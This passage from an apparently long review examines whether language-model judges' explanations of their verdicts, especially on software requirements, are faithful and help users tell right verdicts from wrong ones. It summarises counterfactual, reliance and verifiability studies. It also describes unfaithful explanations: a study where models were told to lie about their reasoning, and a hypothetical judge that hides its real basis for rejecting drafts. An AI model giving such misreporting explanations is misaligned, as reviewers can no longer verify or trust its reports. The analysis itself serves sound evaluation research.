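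Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result may be less favourable because of the type of task. Mayne and colleagues used short, structured cases with two possible answers, whereas Karvonen and colleagues used long conversations selected because the model had behaved oddly. Judging requirements resembles both tasks, since the possible verdicts and the criteria are fixed but the text is free-form. Explaining a routine verdict is probably more like explaining the structured medical cases. The engineer most needs an explanation when the judge rejects a sentence that looks fine, but in that situation the explanation may be no more informative than those of the Qwen models.

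### Changing what the explanation names

Researchers can also make the change that the explanation implies and see what the model does, instead of asking an observer for a prediction. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had the models write the change themselves. Each model classified a text, edited it as little as possible so that its own answer would change, and then classified the edited text from scratch. The two tasks were to decide whether a film review was positive and whether one statement follows from another. The table shows how often the edit worked, averaged over three prompts.

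| Models | Film reviews: smallest / largest | Statements: smallest / largest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (1 and 70 billion parameters) | 4% / 89% | 20% / 89% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 and 72 billion parameters) | 12% / 87% | 51% / 94% |

Across all ten models, each doubling in size went with a rise of about 12 points. The largest models date from 2024, so current judges would probably do at least as well on these tasks.

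However, a successful edit doesn't show that the model can identify which words affected its verdict. In an example from the paper's prompts, the model turns a review that calls a film dull, predictable and unengaging into one that calls it engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. Anyone could reverse the verdict that way without knowing anything about the model. Similarly, if a judge rewrites a whole requirement and then passes it, the new verdict doesn't show that the flaw named in its explanation caused the first one.

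With one of the three prompts, the models first had to list the words behind their answer and then change only those. By the paper's own figures, these edits worked more often than those from the basic prompt in 11 of 20 comparisons, although the paper describes them as less faithful. They also overlapped more with the words people considered important. As in the other studies, more convincing explanations did not reliably predict the model's behaviour better.

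The test closest to the "quickly" example is in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026). Six small open models chose among several candidates with short profiles and explained what was missing from one they had rejected. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B rejected a film because its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence with a date of death, the model switched to that film. It did not switch when Rastogi instead added an unrelated sentence of similar length.

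In a run with about 380 cases, there were only 25 in which adding the missing fact changed the model's choice and adding the unrelated sentence did not. The reverse happened in 7. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the same comparison was inconclusive with other models and with more candidates. Choosing among candidates is also a harder test than judging one requirement, because a candidate can gain the missing fact and still not be the best.

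Rastogi also found that, with six candidates, an unrelated sentence changed the model's choice more often when it was in the rejected candidate's profile (36 cases) than when it was in the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned (9 cases). Even an irrelevant edit to the passage that an explanation refers to can therefore change the model's choice. For "The app shall respond quickly", this is a good reason to put the irrelevant number in the same sentence.

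An explanation can also include a factor that matters but omit one that matters more. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, score the risk of 100 prompts from 1 to 5 and list the three most influential risks. The researchers then removed one risk at a time. In 26% of cases, a risk the model had not listed affected the score more than one it had, although each prompt contained only three or four risks. When the same models recommended financial advisers based on 18 client details, an unlisted detail had more effect than a listed one in 58% of cases.

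*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) compares the factor that a model says drove its choice with the factor that best fits its pattern of choices. In 314 cases where the two differed, removing the stated factor changed the choice 36% of the time, and removing the best-fitting factor changed it 59% of the time. The stated factors were not arbitrary, but an engineer who relied on them would often change the less important factor.

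### True reasons that do not help

An explanation can give a true reason for a rejection and still not tell the user how to succeed. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the limit and owns a suitable home, and either fact disqualifies it. Gemma 4 12B explained only that the assets were too high. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, the home would still disqualify it.

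Suppose a decision has several independent reasons $R_1, \dots, R_m$, each a smallest set of changeable facts that is enough for a denial. If $C$ is the set of changeable facts that the explanation names, some change to those facts can reverse the decision only if

$$C \cap R_i \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for every } i$$

The explanation has to name at least one fact from every reason, so giving one true reason is enough only if it shares a fact with each of the others.

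Arunkumar turned seven sets of rules into programs, three for US benefits (food assistance, public housing and student aid) and four for access to computer systems. The programs made the decisions, and 20 language models explained them, usually in a short note for the records. Arunkumar collected 141,750 explanations of 420 denials, half of which had more than one reason. Another model extracted the facts cited in each explanation, and the programs calculated whether changing them could lead to approval.

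When a denial had several reasons, the five leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, named enough facts in 92% to 99% of cases. Open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters did so in 44% to 97% of cases, and smaller ones in 23% to 70%. When a denial had four or more independent reasons, the commercial models averaged only 84%.

These figures are generous because an explanation counts as a success if any change to the facts it names would work, even one it doesn't suggest. Arunkumar also asked three of the smaller models what the person should change. Applying their advice exactly as written led to approval in only 17% to 21% of cases.

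Checking whether the reasons were true did not reveal the problem. Three language models each rated 2,800 explanations for correctness and gave 84% to 89% of them a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings were little better than chance at separating explanations that could lead to approval from those that could not, scoring 0.56 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. When asked whether changing exactly the named facts would lead to approval, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.92, but Qwen3.8 27B scored only 0.67, so this test also requires a capable model.

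The same problem can arise when a team rejects any requirement that fails one of the nine characteristics. The stopwatch must run "without significant lag or errors". A figure for the lag would make this requirement much less ambiguous and much easier to verify, but the requirement would still not be singular. An engineer told only that the limit is missing will add one and receive another rejection.

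Asking the model for every reason behind its verdict is an easy improvement. In Arunkumar's tests, this raised the success rate of 14 of the 15 open models by 14 to 61 percentage points, though the smaller models gave longer explanations and most of them included more irrelevant facts. The results apply best to teams that use fixed rules to reach the verdict. If a language model reaches the verdict itself, no program can calculate which changes would make the requirement pass, and the only way to find out is to submit the changed requirement.

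### Submitting the rewrite

Lubos and colleagues could have run such a test on Llama 2's suggested rewrites. Raters judged whether the rewrites were better, but the procedure did not include giving them back to the model for a new verdict. The model had reported 392 flaws in the two projects, so 392 more prompts would have shown how often its own rewrites passed. The rewrites of the ten stopwatch requirements that it had called not singular would have been especially informative, since another ten rejections would suggest that no wording could pass.

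A test like this needs a control, because a judge may favour text written in its own style. The researchers could have the same model reword each requirement without fixing the flaw, and submit that version too. If the judge passes the repaired version and fails the reworded one, the flaw described in its explanation probably affects the verdict.

Some tools already reassess requirements after rewriting them. *WiseSpec* (2026), which prepares requirements for generating code, keeps the version with the highest quality score in each round and records any feedback that failed to raise the score. Those records would show which explanations predict the judge's verdicts poorly. But a tool that always keeps the highest-scoring version can also keep changes that raise the score without improving the specification, such as the irrelevant numbers that the number judge would score highly.

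A relevant number can also be wrong. *HiddenLens* (2026), a tool for finding hidden assumptions, can replace "quickly" with a limit of 200 milliseconds for 95% of requests with 1,000 people using the system, but only after an analyst has confirmed the details. If the judge made up those figures, it would probably pass the new sentence as verifiable, and the team might then build something the client never asked for.

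## Warranted trust: whether explanations help users tell good verdicts from bad

An engineer has to decide whether to act on a judge's verdict, so the most direct test of an explanation is whether people who read it accept more of the right verdicts and fewer of the wrong ones.

### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a judge's verdicts, for instance when an engineer rewrites a requirement that the judge rejected. Trust and reliance usually go together, but an engineer who distrusts a judge may still accept its verdicts the day before a deadline. According to Lee and See, trust guides reliance when people can't fully understand a system, as is the case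 with language models.

Reliance can fail in two ways, which Lee and See call misuse and disuse.

| | The verdict is right | The verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The user accepts it** | Good decision | Overreliance (misuse) |
| **The user rejects it** | Underreliance (disuse) | Good decision |

Users who trust a judge more usually accept more of its wrong verdicts as well as more of its right ones, so more trust isn't a success in itself. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts, of which 70 are right. Without explanations, a user accepts 60% of the right verdicts and 60% of the wrong ones. With explanations, the user accepts 80% of each. Agreement with the judge has risen by 20 points, and good decisions (accepting a right verdict or rejecting a wrong one) have risen from 54 to 62. But the user is no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, and now accepts 24 wrong verdicts instead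 of 18. Accepting every verdict would have given 70 good decisions.

A better measure of warranted trust is the gap between the two acceptance rates:

$$D = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong})$$

In the example, $D$ is 0 with and without explanations.

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust in a model warranted if it results from the model's ability to do what the user relies on it to do. Trust that comes from a polished interface is unwarranted, even if the model happens to be good, because the same interface would have made people trust a bad model. They suggest measuring people's trust, making the model worse, and measuring again. If trust doesn't fall, it was unwarranted. An experiment that mixes right and wrong answers applies the same idea to single verdicts.

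### Five groups and an unreliable assistant

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran such an experiment with 125 high school graduates. Each participant saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers by the model DeepSeek-R1. Four of the answers were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems. They earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong.

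The researchers divided the participants into five groups. One saw only the answers. A second also saw a one-sided explanation, in which another model, DeepSeek-V3, argued that the answer was correct. A third saw a two-sided explanation, in which DeepSeek-V3 gave reasons the answer might be correct and reasons it might be incorrect. The last two groups saw the reasoning DeepSeek-R1 produced before answering, one in full and the other in a summary by GPT-4o mini.

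The paper reports precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) and recall (the share of right answers that participants accepted). Because half of the answers were wrong, these two figures give the share of wrong answers that participants accepted:

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}) = \text{recall} \cdot \frac{1 - \text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

For the one-sided explanations, this is $0.750 \times 0.438 / 0.562 = 0.58$.

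| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $D$ (points) | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 8 | 53.8% |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 17 | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 21 | 60.4% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 21 | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 13 | 56.2% |

Another table in the paper gives the acceptance rates directly. Its figures differ from these by about a percentage point, apparently because the two tables include slightly different numbers of participants.

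### Persuasive but not informative?

Palod and colleagues' figures don't quite support their conclusion that full reasoning and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. If an explanation only persuaded people, it would raise acceptance of right and wrong answers about equally, and accuracy would stay near 53.8%. Accuracy was 58.3% with one-sided explanations and 60.4% with full reasoning, the same as with two-sided explanations.

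The paper also states that ordinary explanations increase "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But by that definition, false trust was highest in the group without explanations, at 47%, and between 41% and 44% in the other four groups.

But the groups were small, and most of the differences could be due to chance. The paper doesn't test one-sided explanations against no explanation, but a simple comparison of the counts implied by its table gives a p-value of about 0.04 for the rise in accepted right answers, 0.5 for the rise in accepted wrong answers and 0.4 for the rise in accuracy. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect.) These p-values are slightly too low, because the comparison treats each person's eight judgements as independent. The study therefore offers some evidence that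 one-sided explanations persuade people to accept answers, but it can't show whether they help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

The case for two-sided explanations is also less certain than the paper suggests. Its regression compares them with each of the other four conditions on accuracy and on both acceptance rates. Two of these twelve comparisons are significant. Participants judged more accurately with two-sided explanations than with none ($p = 0.032$), and they accepted fewer wrong answers than with one-sided explanations ($p = 0.017$). However, the paper's simpler estimate of the gain in accuracy is 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero. Simple tests on the counts give p-values of about 0.15 and 0.12 for the same two comparisons. The regression's margins of error look too narrow for a study with at most 100 wrong answers per group. To reliably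 detect a drop from 58% to 47% in the acceptance of wrong answers, a study would need roughly 310 wrong answers per group.

If the drop is real, its value depends on how often the model is right. Two-sided explanations made people reject more wrong answers, but also more right ones. At the acceptance rates in the table, one-sided explanations would lead to more good decisions if the model were right more than about 61% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 is below that level on the NASA requirements, where only about half of the specific flaws it reported matched the experts'. A team may also care more about avoiding one kind of mistake, either accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones.

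A two-sided explanation is only as good as its case against the answer. In the paper's example, a correctly solved integral, that case mostly lists mistakes somebody could make, such as taking an even function for an odd one, without showing that the model made any of them. Objections like these cast the same doubt on every answer. A useful case against the verdict that "The app shall respond quickly" is not verifiable would be that the project's glossary defines "quickly" as within 100 milliseconds, which the engineer can look up.

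Participants were poor judges of whether an explanation helped them. After each problem, Palod and colleagues asked whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations but only 57% of the full reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 produced the answers, but DeepSeek-V3 wrote the one-sided explanations, so they could not describe how DeepSeek-R1 had reached its answers. When participants found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with accepting 36% and judging 67% correctly when they found it unhelpful.

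### What larger trials found

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial with 308 people and general-knowledge questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Half of the answers were again wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $D$ (points) |
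|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

The first value of $D$ is negative because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so the wrong answers looked more likely. As in the exam study, explanations raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones, but Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two effects. Together, the two studies suggest that explanations mostly make people more likely to accept an answer, whether it is right or wrong, and may help them a little in telling right answers from wrong ones.

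Participants rated explanations of right and wrong answers almost the same for how well they justified the answer, at an average of 5.52 and 5.51 on a seven-point scale. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When the answer was right and had no sources, 71% of participants wanted to ask one if there was no explanation, but only 28% did if there was one. An engineer who is similarly satisfied by an explanation may not ask the question that would expose a bad verdict.

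Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured more precisely how well people separate right answers from wrong ones. Participants read a model's answer and explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers calculated how often participants gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. People scored 0.59 to 0.60, while the probabilities that the models themselves assigned to their answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

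In a second experiment, longer explanations raised people's confidence without improving their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 at this with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". In a simulation that kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates improved, but their own choice of answers did not, because most of them lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. The hedges that the DeepQuali experts disliked can still be useful if the judge uses them more often when it is likely to be wrong. Engineers would also be better placed than these participants, because they can usually judge a requirement themselves once they have reason to doubt the verdict.

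*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), the best-known earlier trial, gives little support to two-sided explanations. About 100 participants per condition judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI system was about as accurate as the participants, and everyone with AI help saw its answer and its confidence. On all three tasks, people did better with this help than either they or the system did alone, but adding explanations brought no significant improvement. On the beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with only the answer and confidence, and 88% with highlighted words as well.

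Explaining only the system's preferred answer tended to help people when the system was right, but made them less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions when it was wrong. Explaining the two most likely answers, which is similar to arguing for and against one answer, did not significantly change overall accuracy on any task. Explanations written by people didn't help either, although participants rated them as more useful than the system's.

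The participants in these trials were ordinary internet users, and none of the trials involved specifications. Bansal and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for experts making high-stakes decisions. Professional reviewers of requirements might be harder to persuade, since they can often judge for themselves whether an objection makes sense. But the software engineers in the stopwatch study changed their minds in the model's favour after reading its answers, even about its uniform verdicts on singularity.

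### Whether users notice unfaithful explanations

Users often assume that an explanation describes how the model reached its answer. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and nine of them treated its explanations as at least partly faithful. One said that the step-by-step form made it clear how ChatGPT had reached the answer. The three who firmly rejected that view all knew a lot about language models.

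Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, instructed a model either to describe its reasoning or to lie about it, then asked people to assess the explanations. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, people who saw responses in isolation rated those with unfaithful explanations as equally trustworthy, but when people ranked responses, they trusted the deliberately unfaithful explanations less. The first result is more relevant to a requirements judge, whose users normally see one explanation at a time. The experiment measured only self-reported trust. Also, instructing a model to describe its reasoning doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, so the honest and dishonest explanations may have differed less than the instructions did.

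### Explanations that a reader can check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations often fail because they don't help people verify the answer. In their view, an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it makes this verification possible, and how the system arrived at the answer matters little.

Their main example is a maze. A system reports that a path runs from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can only trust the system or solve the maze. If the system draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Checking a path is much easier than finding one, so even a system that makes more mistakes than the person can be a great help.

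By contrast, a system may highlight "wowed" in a film review and conclude that the review is positive, although the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The highlight is accurate and looks reassuring, but the user still has to read the whole review to check the conclusion.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In the five cases where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, the person and the system together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, they did, but they did equally well when people saw only the system's answers and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, and the tasks also differed in many other ways.

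The trial by Kim and colleagues fits the theory fairly well. Sources let users check an answer, and they were the only addition that both raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. When the answer was wrong, people who clicked on a source judged correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. However, people who click may simply be more careful, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of those a model provides.

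Contradictions also helped people reject wrong answers, because a reader can spot them without outside knowledge. One explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% otherwise. Only three of the explanations contained contradictions, so the particular questions may account for some of this difference.

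### Checking a judge's claims about requirements

According to this theory, an explanation's value depends on what it claims about the requirement. If a judge rejects "The app shall respond quickly" and quotes "quickly" as the vague word, the reviewer can check the objection in seconds. But if the judge calls a requirement unnecessary, the reviewer has to go through all the client's needs to confirm it. That takes about as long as it would without the judge, so a busy reviewer will be tempted to go by how reasonable the explanation sounds.

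A better explanation can reduce this work. Fok and Weld give the example of finding the nearest of three exits from a maze. Drawing the path to one exit doesn't show that it is the nearest, but drawing the shortest paths to all three makes them easy to compare. A reviewer can easily check the claim "requirement 40 repeats requirement 12" if both sentences are quoted, but "requirement 40 is unnecessary" is hard to check. If the judge claims that no need calls for the requirement, it could list the two or three closest needs and state why each falls short. The reviewer would still have to consider needs that nobody wrote down. Claude Opus 4.7 also missed most of the flaws that depend on the client's needs, so explanations probably help users least with these flaws, where they need the most help.

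Sometimes an explanation can also let users verify one verdict but not its opposite. A valid path through a maze proves that the maze has a solution, but an invalid path doesn't prove that it has none. Similarly, two plausible readings of a requirement prove that it is ambiguous, but no quotation can prove that it has only one reading. If the explanation is "the wording is clear and precise", the reviewer has nothing to check and can test the verdict only by looking for a second reading. Explanations can therefore protect users from false alarms much better than from missed flaws.

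When checking a verdict takes too much effort, a reviewer can still rely on the judge sensibly by using its track record. Fok and Weld distinguish two standards for reliance. Under the outcome-graded standard, accepting a verdict is appropriate only if the verdict turns out to be right. Under the strategy-graded standard, which they prefer, it is appropriate if the judge was more likely than the reviewer to be right, given what the reviewer knew. Someone who is right 60% of the time should therefore follow a system that is right 99.999% of the time, and doing so is appropriate even when the system turns out to be wrong. A team could compare a sample of the judge's verdicts with its own and find, for example, that the judge is reliable on vague words but poor on singularity. Reviewers could then accept its verdicts on vague words and ignore those on singularity, without reading any explanations.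 Jacovi and colleagues call trust based on such evidence extrinsic.

### Whether an unfaithful explanation can support warranted trust

The judge described earlier rejects drafts and passes approved requirements, whatever their wording, but explains each rejection by naming a real flaw. Fok and Weld's argument implies that such an explanation can still be good enough for a single decision. They point out that people often solve a problem by intuition and justify the answer afterwards. Even though the justification doesn't describe how they found the answer, it serves its purpose if others can check it.

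The definition by Jacovi and colleagues supports this for a reviewer who checks the objection. The reviewer accepts the objection to "quickly", regardless of the label, because the word is in the sentence and has no limit attached to it. The reviewer would reject the objection if the flaw weren't there, so acceptance depends on whether the judge is right, as warranted trust should.

The case against unfaithful explanations concerns trust in the judge as a whole. Jacovi and colleagues call trust intrinsic when it comes from understanding the model's true reasoning process and finding that it matches what good reasoning should look like. An unfaithful explanation can't provide this kind of trust, because the reasoning the user approves of isn't the model's.

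True explanations can still lead users to trust wrong verdicts. For example, a specification might contain 100 requirements, each with one vague word, and half of them labelled "draft". The judge rejects the 50 drafts, correctly quoting the vague word in each, and passes the rest. A careful reviewer checks all 50 explanations, finds them true, and reasonably concludes that the judge is good at finding vague words. The reviewer's trust in the rejections is warranted, but the reviewer then also trusts the 50 passes, which are all wrong.

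An unfaithful explanation can therefore support warranted trust in a flaw the reviewer has confirmed, but not in verdicts the reviewer hasn't checked. This matters because reviewers use a judge mainly to avoid checking everything. They also tend to check less as the judge builds up a good record, so trust that was warranted at first can gradually become unwarranted.

Faithful explanations would solve part of this problem. If the judge had written "rejected because it is a draft", the reviewer would have known not to trust the passes. But nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it, so a more practical safeguard is to read some of the requirements that the judge passed. In the example, the first one the reviewer read would contain a vague word.
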